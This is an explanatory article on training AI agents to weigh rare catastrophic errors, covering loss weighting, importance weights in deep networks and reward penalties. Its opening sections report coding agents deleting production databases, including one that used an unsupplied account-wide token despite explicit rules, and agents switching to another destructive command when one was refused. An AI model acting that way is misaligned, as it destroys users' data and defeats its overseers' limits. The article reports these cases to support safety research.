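# Teaching AI agents to weight rare catastrophic mistakes above routine errors

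## What makes a rare, severe mistake hard to learn from

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks by taking actions, from moves in a game to commands on a company's servers. Most of them learn from large numbers of examples, and the usual training methods weight errors by how often they occur. These methods work for routine errors, which are frequent, minor and recoverable, so an agent can repeat them while it improves. But a catastrophic mistake, one whose harm is so large or irreversible that it should not happen twice, barely changes what the system learns if it appears only once in the training data. Researchers have tried to correct for this by giving severe errors more weight, by penalizing or replaying them, by placing a separate safety component between the agent and the world, and most recently by having agents keep written lessons. Any such method should permanently stop the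 system from making the severe mistake after one or a few examples, without making it too cautious elsewhere or causing it to lose other skills.

### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage reservations and customer records. A production database is the live one that customers depend on. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reported that the agent had been working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system where developers test changes. The agent was Cursor, made by Anysphere, and it ran on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6.

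Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, published its own account, so the central facts do not rest only on the victim's word. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found an access token (a digital key) on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, the storage unit that held the database. The token gave access to everything in the customer's Railway account. Railway's dashboard would have delayed the deletion for 48 hours, but the agent used the programming interface, which deleted the volume immediately, offered no way to undo it, and made the backups look unavailable. Railway also kept off-site copies. It recovered the data and has since added the 48-hour delay to the interface. In *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, Farrant (2026) reported for Euronews that the outage lasted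 more than 30 hours and that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, confirmed the recovery the following Monday.

Crane is the only source for other details. According to the Australian Computer Society (ACS), he said that the deletion took nine seconds, that the agent chose it "entirely on its own initiative" to fix a credential mismatch, and that the project's configuration contained explicit safety rules. His early statement that three months of reservations were gone turned out to be wrong. Live Science was still waiting for a reply from Anthropic when it published, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Anthropic or Cursor when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

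When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the rules it had broken and described deleting a volume as "the most destructive, irreversible action possible". This explanation drew the most attention, but it is the weakest evidence. Live Science cautions that a language model generates such text from patterns in its training data and from the current conversation. The explanation is therefore a poor guide to what caused the deletion, though it does suggest that the model could rank the action by harm when asked. The agent also learned nothing from writing it. The model's weights, the adjustable numbers that shape its behavior, did not change, and a new session would start with no record of the event unless somebody stored one.

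The PocketOS deletion was not a routine error, even though the data was recovered. Such failures are rare in any one company's records, but they keep happening. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, compare it with two earlier deletions. In all three, they note, instructions failed to stop the agent, and the data survived in a layer that the agent could not reach. In July 2025 a Replit agent wiped a database during a declared change freeze; Fortune (2025) put the loss at records on more than 1,200 executives, which a rollback later restored. In February 2026 an agent working for DataTalks.Club destroyed a production database and its automated snapshots. Three months after the PocketOS deletion, Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("Database destroyed. My fault"), reported that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, had confused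 production with test and wiped a database, and that backups saved only part of the data.

### What an average does to a single disaster

A neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all these agents, turns an input into an output by way of its weights. A coding agent's network takes in the conversation and files so far and returns a probability for each possible continuation. Training compares this output with a better one and expresses the gap as a number, the loss. A common choice is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the right continuation: the loss is 0 when p is 1 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The loss over a training set of N examples is the average

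L(θ) = (1/N) · [ℓ₁(θ) + ℓ₂(θ) + … + ℓ_N(θ)],

where θ stands for all the weights together and ℓᵢ for the loss on example i. The gradient ∇L gives, for every weight, how fast the average loss rises when that weight goes up a little. A gradient update moves all the weights a small step the other way, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), with η as the step size, and training repeats the step many thousands of times.

Averaging the loss equally over training examples ignores severity, meaning how much harm an error does. Suppose a training set holds 10,000 equally weighted examples of an agent at work, and one of them is the PocketOS deletion. If the loss on that example is of typical size, it makes up one ten-thousandth of the total, the same as if the agent had misspelled a variable name instead. The share is larger if the network gave the safe action a low probability. At 1 percent, the loss is about 4.6, and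 if the other 9,999 examples average 0.1, the share is 4.6/1,004.5, a little under half a percent. But a harmless slip would have the same share if the network had given the right action the same 1 percent chance.

An error's share of the loss can differ greatly from its share of the actual harm. Suppose the same 10,000 examples contain 300 routine errors that each do one unit of harm, plus the deletion, which does 100,000. The deletion then accounts for 99.7 percent of the harm but is only one of 301 errors. If every error adds 1 to the summed loss, a change to the weights that removes ten routine errors lowers the average loss by 0.001, while a change that removes the deletion lowers it by 0.0001. When the two changes conflict, training favors the first. In practice, each update also uses a small random batch instead of the whole set. With batches of 100, a full pass through the data takes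 100 updates, and 99 of them use batches that don't include the deletion.

Many agents learn from the consequences of their actions rather than from correct answers. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to increase the expected total reward. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, write this quantity as E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], where R is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, the sum is over time, and γ discounts later rewards. A designer can encode severity in the reward, for example by setting the reward for a deletion at −100,000. But the expectation still multiplies that number by the probability of a deletion, which the agent can estimate only from experience. Large penalties also cause other problems, including agents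 that return to the punished mistake.

Reinforcement learning agents often keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which training draws examples. If the buffer holds 10,000 experiences and training draws 32 at random for each update, a single disaster appears in about one of every 310 updates. Once the buffer is full, new experience typically replaces the oldest, so the disaster eventually drops out of training.

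Learning from average performance works when no single error does much harm. *Low-stakes alignment*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, calls a situation low-stakes if only the system's average behavior matters over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. A routine error can then recur a few hundred times while retraining brings the average error rate down. His earlier *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) covers the opposite case, defining a catastrophe as an event so bad that people will not accept it even once. Ordinary machine learning typically has no reliable way to avoid such an event without strong statistical assumptions, so Christiano scores a learner separately on its probability of catastrophic failure and on the reward it earns if no failure occurs.

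That standard is stricter than forbidding only repeat catastrophes, and it requires a judge who can recognize catastrophes in imagined episodes before the agent has acted. Shperberg and colleagues allow the first occurrence of a catastrophic action and forbid the second, because designers cannot foresee every such action. In their example, a self-driving car may repeatedly try poor rates of acceleration as it learns, but once it has rear-ended another car it should never do so again. They add that the usual measures of a learning agent (whether its policy ends up optimal, how many poor actions it takes on the way, how much reward it collects) do not capture this requirement.

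Current coding agents do not seem to make up for the missing severity by being more cautious themselves. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 69 kinds of software-operations task, many of them deletions, and varied the wording so that the same operation targeted either a contained development system or a shared production system where mistakes could not be undone. The higher stakes barely reduced how often the agents acted. In 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the runs in which they acted, depending on the agent and model, they touched the wrong object or exceeded the scope of the request. Most of the instructions were deliberately vague, so a careful user would probably see lower rates, but the vagueness is a weaker explanation for why the agents responded so little to the stakes.

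Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier learning when a network trains on other data. The word "catastrophic" describes the forgetting, not any harm in the world. It happens because many skills depend on the same weights, so an update for one can disturb another. Heavy training on the PocketOS deletion could therefore make the agent somewhat worse at writing ordinary database code, and later training on other work could gradually erase what it had learned about deletions.

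### One failure fits many rules

Suppose training did give the deletion its full weight. The agent would still have a single example, and a single example does not determine the lesson. "Never delete", "never delete in production" and "never delete this database" all forbid what happened at PocketOS. They come apart in the next case:

| New situation | Is deletion acceptable? | "Never delete" | "Never delete in production" | "Never delete this database" |
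|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same database, in the same circumstances | No | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Another customer's live database | No | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| A staging database whose contents colleagues still need | No | Blocks | Allows | Allows |
| Test junk in staging, at the user's request | Yes | Blocks | Allows | Allows |
| Expired records in another live database, at the user's request | Yes | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |

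Only the top row is in the data, and each rule gives the wrong answer for two of the other four. Other rules fit the failure equally well, such as never using a credential that the task did not supply, asking before any irreversible step, or doing no work on Fridays, because April 24 was a Friday. A person would dismiss the Friday rule at once from what they know about databases and calendars. A trained network has a good deal of this knowledge too. But a gradient update on one example makes the safe response more probable through whatever change in the weights achieves it, and nothing in the example indicates which features of the situation mattered.

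Whether a command is catastrophic can depend on where the agent runs it. Kaya and colleagues ran small open models as database agents and gave them jobs such as clearing old test data out of staging. On one database engine, Valkey, every connection starts in database 0, where the experimenters had put the production data. In 23 trials, an agent issued the command that empties the current database, intending to empty staging, and emptied production instead. The same command would have emptied staging if the agent had first switched to database 1. Banning the command would therefore interfere with legitimate work, and a rule about production helps only if the agent keeps track of which database it is in.

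It can also be unclear which action was the mistake. Shperberg and colleagues describe a chain of states s₁ → s₂ → … → sₙ in which only the last is unsafe, but every available action leads to the next state. A lesson about the final step comes too late, because the mistake was the action that led into s₁. The PocketOS agent could have stopped at any moment before the final call, but observers might still disagree about where it went wrong. One might blame its use of a key from an unrelated file, another its apparent guess that the volume belonged only to staging, and they would draw different lessons. People made some of the other possible mistakes when they chose an account-wide token and an interface that deleted without delay.

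### Four tests for a remedy

A method for learning from severe mistakes has to pass four tests together, because some of them are trivial to pass alone. For example, an agent can avoid deleting another database by refusing every command, and it can keep all its other skills by learning nothing from the mistake.

The closest precedent comes from Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*. They had an agent write a lesson after each episode, put the lesson into its memory, and measured the effect on four groups of cases: the original episode, near variants where the lesson should help, superficially similar cases where it should not apply, and tasks that the agent already solved. For a group C, the effect of lesson u is

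Δ_C(u) = (1/|C|) · Σ [J(Θ ⊕ u, x) − J(Θ, x)], summed over the cases x in C,

which is the average change in the score J when the lesson joins the agent's existing state Θ. Many lessons helped on the near variants and did harm on the similar-looking cases, and broad, loosely worded lessons did the most harm. These were ordinary tasks and not disasters, so the design carries over to severe mistakes more safely than the size of the effects.

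The first requirement is durable avoidance, meaning the agent does not repeat the mistake in later sessions or after further training. One clean retry is poor evidence of this. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) covers 185 earlier mistakes by an agent on three benchmarks. In the paper's method, the agent directs its own repair of a mistake and keeps the resulting lesson. Of the repairs made this way, 76.9 percent held through a second encounter with the task and 67.3 percent through a third, compared with 52.4 and 42.9 percent without the method. Losing a third of the repairs by the third encounter may be acceptable on benchmark puzzles but would not be for production databases, where the failure is also so rare that its rate is hard to measure.

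The lesson from one severe mistake also has to cover related dangers. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* relays a developer's allegation, from a Reddit post since deleted, that the coding agent Claude Code removed 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. A rule about databases would not have covered such a case. Kaya and colleagues directly observed an agent replacing one destructive command with another. When the database refused a command to empty or drop a table, the agent deleted rows from the same table with a different command in 6 of 36 paired trials on one engine and 8 of 36 on another.

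Some evidence suggests that safe behavior is harder to transfer to new tasks than behavior learned without safety requirements. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), agents learned customer-management tasks in a web browser by imitating a teacher model, whose instructions either included safety requirements or did not. On tasks from the training set, the imitation error was about the same with the requirements (16.5) as without them (15.8). On new tasks, it rose to 25.9 with the requirements but only to 16.9 without them.

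Another difficulty is look-alike cases, which resemble the failure on the surface but in which the action is safe. A lesson that also blocks or distorts safe behavior is an overgeneralization. The risk is considerable for a coding agent because deletion is part of the job. Ji and colleagues list stale branches and old artifacts among what such work routinely removes. *Sentry* (2026) gives a small example from a simulated shopping site. A fixed warning about lack of progress got an agent out of a fruitless search loop. In a later task, the same warning fired after the agent had chosen valid product options, and the agent left the page and lost its selections.

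Finally, the agent must keep its other skills, including those unrelated to the failure. Kaya and colleagues use control tasks, such as marking a particular order as shipped, which an agent should handle as well after a lesson about deletion as before it. When the lesson is taught by changing the agent's weights, the agent may lose these skills through catastrophic forgetting. Written lessons don't change the weights, but they can do similar damage. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the broad lessons that misfired on similar-looking cases also lowered scores on tasks the agent had already mastered.

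## Weighting the training loss by the cost of an error

The most direct way to bring severity into training is to put a price on each kind of error. Researchers call this cost-sensitive learning, and it usually begins with a cost matrix, a table that assigns a cost to every combination of decision and outcome. Suppose an agent checks each action before taking it, and either lets the action through or flags it as dangerous and stops. The matrix then has four cells:

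| Decision | The action is safe | The action is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Let it through | 0 | c_FN (missed danger) |
| Flag it and stop | c_FP (false alarm) | 0 |

The subscripts stand for "false negative" and "false positive". For a coding agent, a false positive might make a user spend a minute confirming a harmless command, while a false negative might result in a company losing its database.

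### A threshold for stopping

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the best decision from such a matrix. Let p be the probability that the action is dangerous. Flagging is a mistake only if the action is safe, so it costs (1 − p)·c_FP on average. Letting the action through costs p·c_FN on average. Flagging is at least as cheap when

(1 − p)·c_FP ≤ p·c_FN, which rearranges to p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

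If a missed danger has a loss of 1,000 and a false alarm has a loss of 1, the threshold for stopping is a 1/1,001 probability of danger, or just under 0.001. The agent should then stop before an action that is 99.8 percent likely to be safe.

The cost of an error can also differ from case to case. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2 percent of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud reaches about 15 percent, but a $10,000 payment at about 2 percent. A coding agent's threshold could vary in the same way with the value of what a command would destroy.

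A threshold applies after training, so it doesn't change the network's weights and cannot cause catastrophic forgetting. A developer who learns that deletions do more harm than expected can adjust for this by changing one number. But the rule works only if the probability p is accurate near the threshold, and a single disaster provides very little evidence about p.

Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 training examples in the previous section involve a deletion, and one of those deletions was the disaster. The observed rate is 0.002, twice the threshold, so an agent that treated it as the true rate would flag every deletion. But one disaster in 500 deletions is compatible with a wide range of true rates, and the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.00005 to 0.011. If the true rate is 0.0002, flagging 10,000 deletions costs 10,000, five times the average cost of 2,000 for letting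 them all through. If the true rate is 0.002, letting them through costs 20,000 on average, so flagging them is better. One disaster is too little data to determine which case applies. An average rate over all deletions would also not be enough, because the risk depends on which database the agent is about to delete.

More severe errors make the problem harder. If the missed danger is given a weight of 100,000, the threshold falls to about 0.00001. Showing by counting alone, with 95 percent confidence, that a type of action leads to disaster less often than that would take about 300,000 trials without a disaster, compared with about 3,000 for the threshold of 0.001.

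A language model can use its general knowledge about databases instead of estimating risk by counting, so it may well rank a production deletion as riskier than a staging deletion. But applying the threshold also requires accurate probabilities. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, a simple statistical method, tend to rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. He advises finding a suitable cutoff by experiment, which again requires many labeled dangerous cases.

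### Weights inside the loss, and what they cost in variance

Instead of adjusting decisions after training, developers can put the costs into the loss itself:

L_w(θ) = (1/N) · [w₁ℓ₁(θ) + w₂ℓ₂(θ) + … + w_Nℓ_N(θ)],

where wᵢ is the weight of example i. A weight of 1,000 has the same effect on this sum as 1,000 copies of the example. Such weights are closely related to the threshold. Elkan proved that a classifier with the ordinary cutoff of 0.5 can be made to act on a threshold p* if its developer multiplies the number of safe training examples by p*/(1 − p*). With costs of 1,000 and 1 that factor is 1/1,000, and multiplying the weight of the dangerous examples by 1,000 does the same job. He nevertheless recommended training on the data as they are and applying the threshold afterwards, because changing the balance had little effect on the standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods of the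 time.

Statisticians use the same device, under the name importance weighting, when their data come from one population and their question concerns another. They weight each example by the ratio of its probability in the second population to its probability in the first. A severity weight can be read this way too, as training for an imaginary world in which disasters are as common as they are harmful. (Agents that draw rare experiences from a replay buffer more often use related weights to correct for the uneven sampling.)

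Large weights make the result depend on very few examples. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which gives the number of equally weighted examples whose average would be just as noisy, provided that all the losses vary by similar amounts. With 9,999 routine examples at weight 1 and one disaster at weight 10,000, the weights sum to 19,999 and their squares to 100,009,999. The effective sample size is therefore 4.0. The disaster holds half of the total weight, so whatever is accidental about that one example enters the average at half strength, however many routine examples surround it. Smaller weights cost less but also achieve less:

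| Weight on the one disaster | Its share of the total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 100 | 1% | 5,100 |
| 1,000 | 9% | 120 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 4 |
| 100,000 | 91% | 1.2 |

The network still learns ordinary coding from the other 9,996 examples. The effective sample of four describes how much the overall training target would change if a different disaster had happened. If the PocketOS agent had deleted a storage bucket on a Tuesday instead of a volume on a Friday, half of the weighted loss would concern a different event. A severity weight can therefore lead to overgeneralization, because it raises the influence of the incidental details along with that of the mistake.

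The weight also makes individual updates uneven. With random batches of 100, the one update per pass that includes the disaster has a total weight of 10,099 instead of 100. That step can be about a hundred times as large as usual, and nearly all of it comes from a single example. Many developers limit the size of each step, which undoes part of the weighting.

*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) describes the usual compromise, which is to raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1. Full importance weights give the right answer on average but are numerically unstable in small samples. Raising them to such a power makes training more stable but biases the answer. With a power of one half, the weight of 10,000 becomes 100, which by the table restores the effective sample size to about 5,100 but reduces the disaster's share of the total weight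 to 1 percent.

### Why the effect fades in deep networks

A simple model can't get every training example right, and the loss weights determine which errors it makes. A deep network is often large enough to get them all right. It then no longer has to trade off errors between examples, so the effect of the weights is less clear.

*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019) reports an experiment in which Byrd and Lipton trained an image network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 pictures of each. They weighted one class more heavily than the other, by ratios of up to 256 to 1 in either direction, and counted how often each network answered "dog" for new pictures. Early in training, the answers followed the weights closely. After 1,000 passes through the data, there was no clear relation between the two. On average, 82 percent of the 17 differently weighted models gave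 the same label on a given picture, compared with 78 percent of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 82 percent comes from majority votes over nine runs, which removes some random variation. They do suggest that a weight of 256 changed the final network no more than a different random starting point did.

Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern in other settings, including when they trained BERT, an early language model, to recognize paraphrases. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated the cat and dog experiment on a smaller scale, with weights of up to 128 to 1 and three runs per setting. The differences between the weightings had disappeared by about the 230th pass.

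By the time the effect of the weight fades in these experiments, the network gets the weighted example right, and it would probably have done so with a weight of 1. The weight loses its influence on how the network generalizes to new cases. For the PocketOS deletion, this means that long training would teach the safe response to that exact session with or without a large weight, and that the weight would not determine whether the network also responded safely when handling another customer's database.

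The reason lies in the shape of the loss. Call the margin m the strength with which the network prefers the right answer on an example. When m is large, the usual loss is close to e^(−m). Multiplying by a weight w gives

w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w)),

so a weight acts like a fixed subtraction from the margin. For w = 10,000, the subtraction is 9.2. That is a big handicap when the margins are around 10. But a network that already gets everything right can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its answers, so the margins keep growing, and once they are around 1,000 a difference of 9.2 hardly matters.

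Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, turned this into a theorem. They start with linear classifiers, which separate two classes by a flat boundary, and with data that such a boundary can separate. Training then approaches the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides, whatever the weights, as long as the weights are bounded. After t steps on n examples, the distance from that final direction is at most a constant times

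(log n + D(p*‖w) + M) / (γ* · log t),

where γ* is the widest possible margin, M limits how large the weights may be, and D(p*‖w) measures the mismatch between the weights and an ideal set p* that concentrates on the examples nearest the boundary. The weights appear only in the numerator, so their effect vanishes as t grows. It may vanish very slowly. To halve the bound, training has to square the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

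On this account, weights do change how fast training reaches its end point, and if training stops earlier, the network still reflects them. The weights that speed up training most are large for the difficult examples near the boundary. But a catastrophic mistake can be easy to recognize despite its severity, and a large weight on it would then match those weights poorly.

Weights also have a permanent effect on any part of the data that the model cannot separate. In principle, this is very useful for an agent whose records do not show whether a volume belongs to staging or production. Deleting a volume with the same description will sometimes be safe and sometimes disastrous, and the weights will determine how cautious the agent becomes. But a deep network can often separate such cases by memorizing irrelevant details. Byrd and Lipton gave 5 percent of their training pictures the wrong label,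 which made the true classes overlap. The network fitted the wrong labels too, and the weights still had little effect.

Xu and colleagues prove a somewhat weaker result for deep networks. They show that the margin approaches the same optimum for any bounded weights, but their assumptions exclude some common features of real networks, and their illustrations use a network with only five hidden units. The larger experiments are therefore better evidence that the effect of weighting fades in practice, and the theorem mainly explains why.

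### What preserves the weights

Anything that keeps the margins from growing without limit preserves some of the effect of the importance weights. Early stopping does this by ending training before the effect has faded, and L2 regularization does it by adding a penalty for large network weights to the loss. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, L2 regularization restored part of the effect, while dropout, which switches off random units during training and does not penalize large weights, restored none. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, preserved some of the effect for reasons they could not establish.

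These remedies make it hard to set the weight for a disaster. A developer may choose a weight of 1,000 because the harm is a thousand times as great, but how strongly the trained network avoids disasters will also depend on the regularization strength and the stopping time, which developers normally choose for other reasons. Byrd and Lipton leave open whether there is a principled way to choose these settings. Xu and colleagues add that strong regularization may not improve performance on new cases, because it also changes the margins.

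Early stopping helps because weights change the order in which a network learns classes. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Standard training separated the common digits from each other by step 40, but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights inversely proportional to frequency, the network improved on all four together and distinguished them by step 70. In the simplified mathematical model they use to explain this, weighted and unweighted training eventually reach the same solution. The weights thus speed up learning of the rare classes, and a developer keeps that benefit by stopping before unweighted training would have caught up.

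Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, changed the loss instead. They replaced its exponential tail with one that falls more slowly, for example as 1/m, where m is the margin. An example of weight 4 then has the same loss as an unweighted one only if its margin is four times as large, and this ratio does not shrink as the margins grow. On two image datasets, the weighted new loss gave up to 9 percent higher test accuracy than weighted cross-entropy, the usual loss, even when the networks trained until they fitted every example.

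Their theory also suggests how large the weights might need to be. In an idealized setting where each class forms one compact cluster, the weight on the rare class should grow with the cube of the imbalance. For one disaster among 9,999 routine examples, the weight would be about a trillion. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues used much smaller exponents, the largest that still allowed stable training. The rarest group in either dataset had 33 pictures.

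Another option is to remove common examples. When Byrd and Lipton discarded part of one class, the network's answers shifted noticeably and stayed shifted, and weights that should have canceled the imbalance did not. Removing examples works when both classes are large. If the data contain only one disaster, a balanced training set would have only one routine example.

### Severity weights in language models

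Fading is a smaller concern when developers fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further on a limited set of examples. Ordinary fine-tuning stops early enough for the weights to matter. BERT users typically made three or four passes through the data, while in Byrd and Lipton's experiments the effect of the more extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle.

Weighting severe cases also requires someone to write the right response to each one, because a language model's loss rewards it for reproducing the text in the training example. The record of the PocketOS session contains the deletion command, so training on it unchanged with a weight of 10,000 would make the model more likely to issue that command.

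Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, applied severity weights to air traffic control. Their models read a controller's instruction and extract its parts, such as the aircraft's callsign, the altitude and the heading. Forty controllers from China, Singapore and India rated how serious it would be to miss each type of information. The callsign, altitude and runway received a weight of 1, the heading 0.8 and the radio frequency 0.4. These weights go into a score called AR-Geo, for which each action in an instruction receives

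exp( Σ wᵢ · ln(ε + mᵢ) / Σ wᵢ ),

where mᵢ is 1 if the model recovered part i and 0 if it did not, and ε is 0.00001. If the model misses the action altogether, the score is 0. Because this is a weighted geometric mean, correct minor details cannot make up for a serious omission. In one worked example, missing the frequency gives 0.148 and missing the heading gives 0.021, whereas an ordinary weighted average would give 0.833 and 0.667.

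Chang and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on 2,035 labeled instructions. They froze the original model and trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights. They trained one adapter with the ordinary loss and another with a loss that gave more weight to the words that carry critical information. On 500 new instructions, AR-Geo was 0.515 with the ordinary loss and 0.686 with the weighted one. The share of headings that the model extracted exactly, or heading recall, rose from 20.8 to 67.7 percent.

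However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights, because the ordinary version trained for two passes through the data and the weighted version for three. An unweighted measure of accuracy also rose, from 0.700 to 0.772. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that the weights improved safety without making performance worse elsewhere, but the extra pass could also have raised both scores.

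The heading figure is probably less dramatic than it looks. The score requires the model to mark exactly the right words, and models often mark "turn left heading two eight zero" as one piece where the labels have two. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B kept the heading number somewhere in the relevant part of its answer in 69 of 93 cases. Without any training, better prompts with rules and examples raised average heading recall across four models from 20.9 to 76.9 percent. A good part of the improvement may therefore come from learning where the labels begin and end.

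In a second task, the models judged how dangerous an error in a pilot's reply was. The loss gave extreme cases a weight of 2, critical ones 1.5 and correct replies 0.7. These weights are mild. With a mix of cases like the test set's, 1,000 weighted examples would have an effective sample size of about 880. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy in rating the danger from 38.2 to 90.6 percent and reduced the share of replies whose danger it underrated from 15.7 to 8.3 percent. For Llama-3.1-8B, that share rose from 3.1 to 8.0 percent, even though the loss favored severe cases and the model's accuracy also improved greatly. Chang and colleagues report no unweighted fine-tuning for this task, so it is unknown how much the weights contributed to these results.

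The evidence from medical text is weaker. Alansary, Mohamed and Hamdi (2026), in *Severity-Aware Weighted Loss for Arabic Medical Text Generation*, fine-tuned ten small language models on 32,000 pairs of patients' complaints and professional answers. A separate classifier estimated the probability that each complaint was non-critical, neutral or critical, and the loss for that pair received the weight

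w = 0.5 · p(non-critical) + 1 · p(neutral) + 1.5 · p(critical).

Models scored higher with the weighted loss than with the ordinary one in every case with results for both. AraGPT2-Base scored 54.04 percent before fine-tuning, 59.71 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 66.14 percent after fine-tuning with the severity weights.

Several details make it doubtful that severity explains the gain. The classifier was right only about 52 percent of the time, and its probabilities were close to even. For the three complaints that Alansary and colleagues print as representative examples, the formula gives weights of 1.02, 0.96 and 0.97, which hardly differ from no weighting. They also tried a milder and a stronger version. For AraGPT2-Medium, these scored 60.48 and 60.55 percent, barely above the 60.14 percent of ordinary fine-tuning, while the version halfway between them scored 67.18 percent.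 A real effect of severity would be unlikely to appear only in the middle. As written, their formulas also sum the ordinary loss over the words of an answer but average the weighted loss, which would change the size of the training steps. They do not name the measure behind their percentages. They also do not report results for critical complaints separately, so a model could have improved entirely on the mild ones.

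Both projects also had thousands of labeled cases, including many severe ones. Neither trained a model on only one severe error and then tested it on related cases, which is the situation a company faces after its first deleted database.

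## Large penalties, and why agents return to a punished mistake

In reinforcement learning, the developer attaches a large negative reward, or penalty, to the disaster and leaves the agent to find a better action. A weighted loss, by contrast, requires someone to write out the right response to each severe case. Penalties reduce disasters in experiments, but a rare disaster needs a very large penalty, and penalties that large make learning harder.

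### How large the penalty must be

Suppose a coding agent can follow one of two policies. The careful policy asks the user before every deletion and earns 0 per episode, an episode being one complete attempt at a task. The risky policy never asks. It saves time, which earns it 1 per episode, but in one episode out of 100,000 it destroys a production database. If p is the probability of the disaster and r the penalty, the risky policy earns on average

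1 − p·r,

so the careful policy is better only if r is larger than 1/p, or 100,000. With a penalty of 50,000, the risky policy still averages 0.5, and an agent that maximizes its expected reward should choose it.

The agent also has to estimate these averages from experience. At r = 100,000, the variance of the risky policy's return is about p·r² = 100,000, so the standard deviation is about 316. Averaging over n episodes reduces the standard error to 316/√n. Getting it down to 0.1 takes about ten million episodes, in which the agent would destroy about 100 databases.

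A larger penalty does not help an agent that has yet to see a disaster. After 100,000 episodes of the risky policy, there is a 37 percent chance that no disaster has occurred, in which case the agent estimates the policy's value at exactly 1 per episode, whatever the penalty. Bad luck can also make an agent too cautious. If the true rate of disaster is one in a million, the risky policy is worth 0.9 per episode and the agent should keep it. But if a disaster occurs in the first 1,000 episodes, the average over those episodes is about −99. An agent that gives up the policy at that point never collects the data that would correct its estimate.

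The same problem led Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, to conclude that penalties alone cannot make a self-driving car safe. In their analysis, a car learns to overtake. An ordinary attempt has a return R between −1 and 1, and an accident, with probability p, has a return of −r. They prove that

Var[R] ≥ p·r² − (p·r + 1 − p)²,

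which is close to p·r² once r is at least 1/p. They want an accident rate of about one in a billion, so the penalty must be far above a billion. Even at exactly one billion, the standard deviation is about 31,600, while ordinary attempts differ by at most 2.

This noise enters the network's weights through the gradient. A common estimate of the gradient multiplies an episode's return by the direction of weight change that would make its actions more probable. In the database example, 99,999 episodes each push the agent toward deleting without asking with a strength of 1, and one episode pushes back with a strength of about 100,000. The pushes balance over the long run, but any stretch of training without a disaster moves the agent the wrong way. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the typical return, from each return. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this only shifts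 the difficulty to the baseline, which becomes just as hard to estimate.

They add that a learner needs about 1/p episodes on average to encounter one accident, so they put the safety rules in a fixed part of the system that does not learn. The argument assumes that the learner finds out about accidents only by having them, at their natural rate. But a simulator can stage accidents more often, and a language model learns about deleted databases from its training text before it works with a database. The bound applies most directly to an agent that learns about the danger only from the penalty.

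### Clipped rewards

Some training methods discard the size of the penalty before it reaches the network. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes agents that learned seven video games with the same network design and settings. Scores differ greatly between games, so during training every positive reward became 1 and every negative reward became −1. This made it easier to use one step size for all the games. The drawback, acknowledged in the paper, is that the agent cannot distinguish rewards of different sizes.

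Clipping reduces the penalty for deleting a database from 100,000 to 1. The risky policy then averages 0.99999 per episode, and it would remain the better choice even if half of its episodes ended in disaster. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) calls this effect aliasing, because the agent cannot distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000, although the two may come from very different situations. Researchers still use clipping in work on these games. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026), for example, clips rewards to −1, 0 and 1 in training and reports the unclipped scores.

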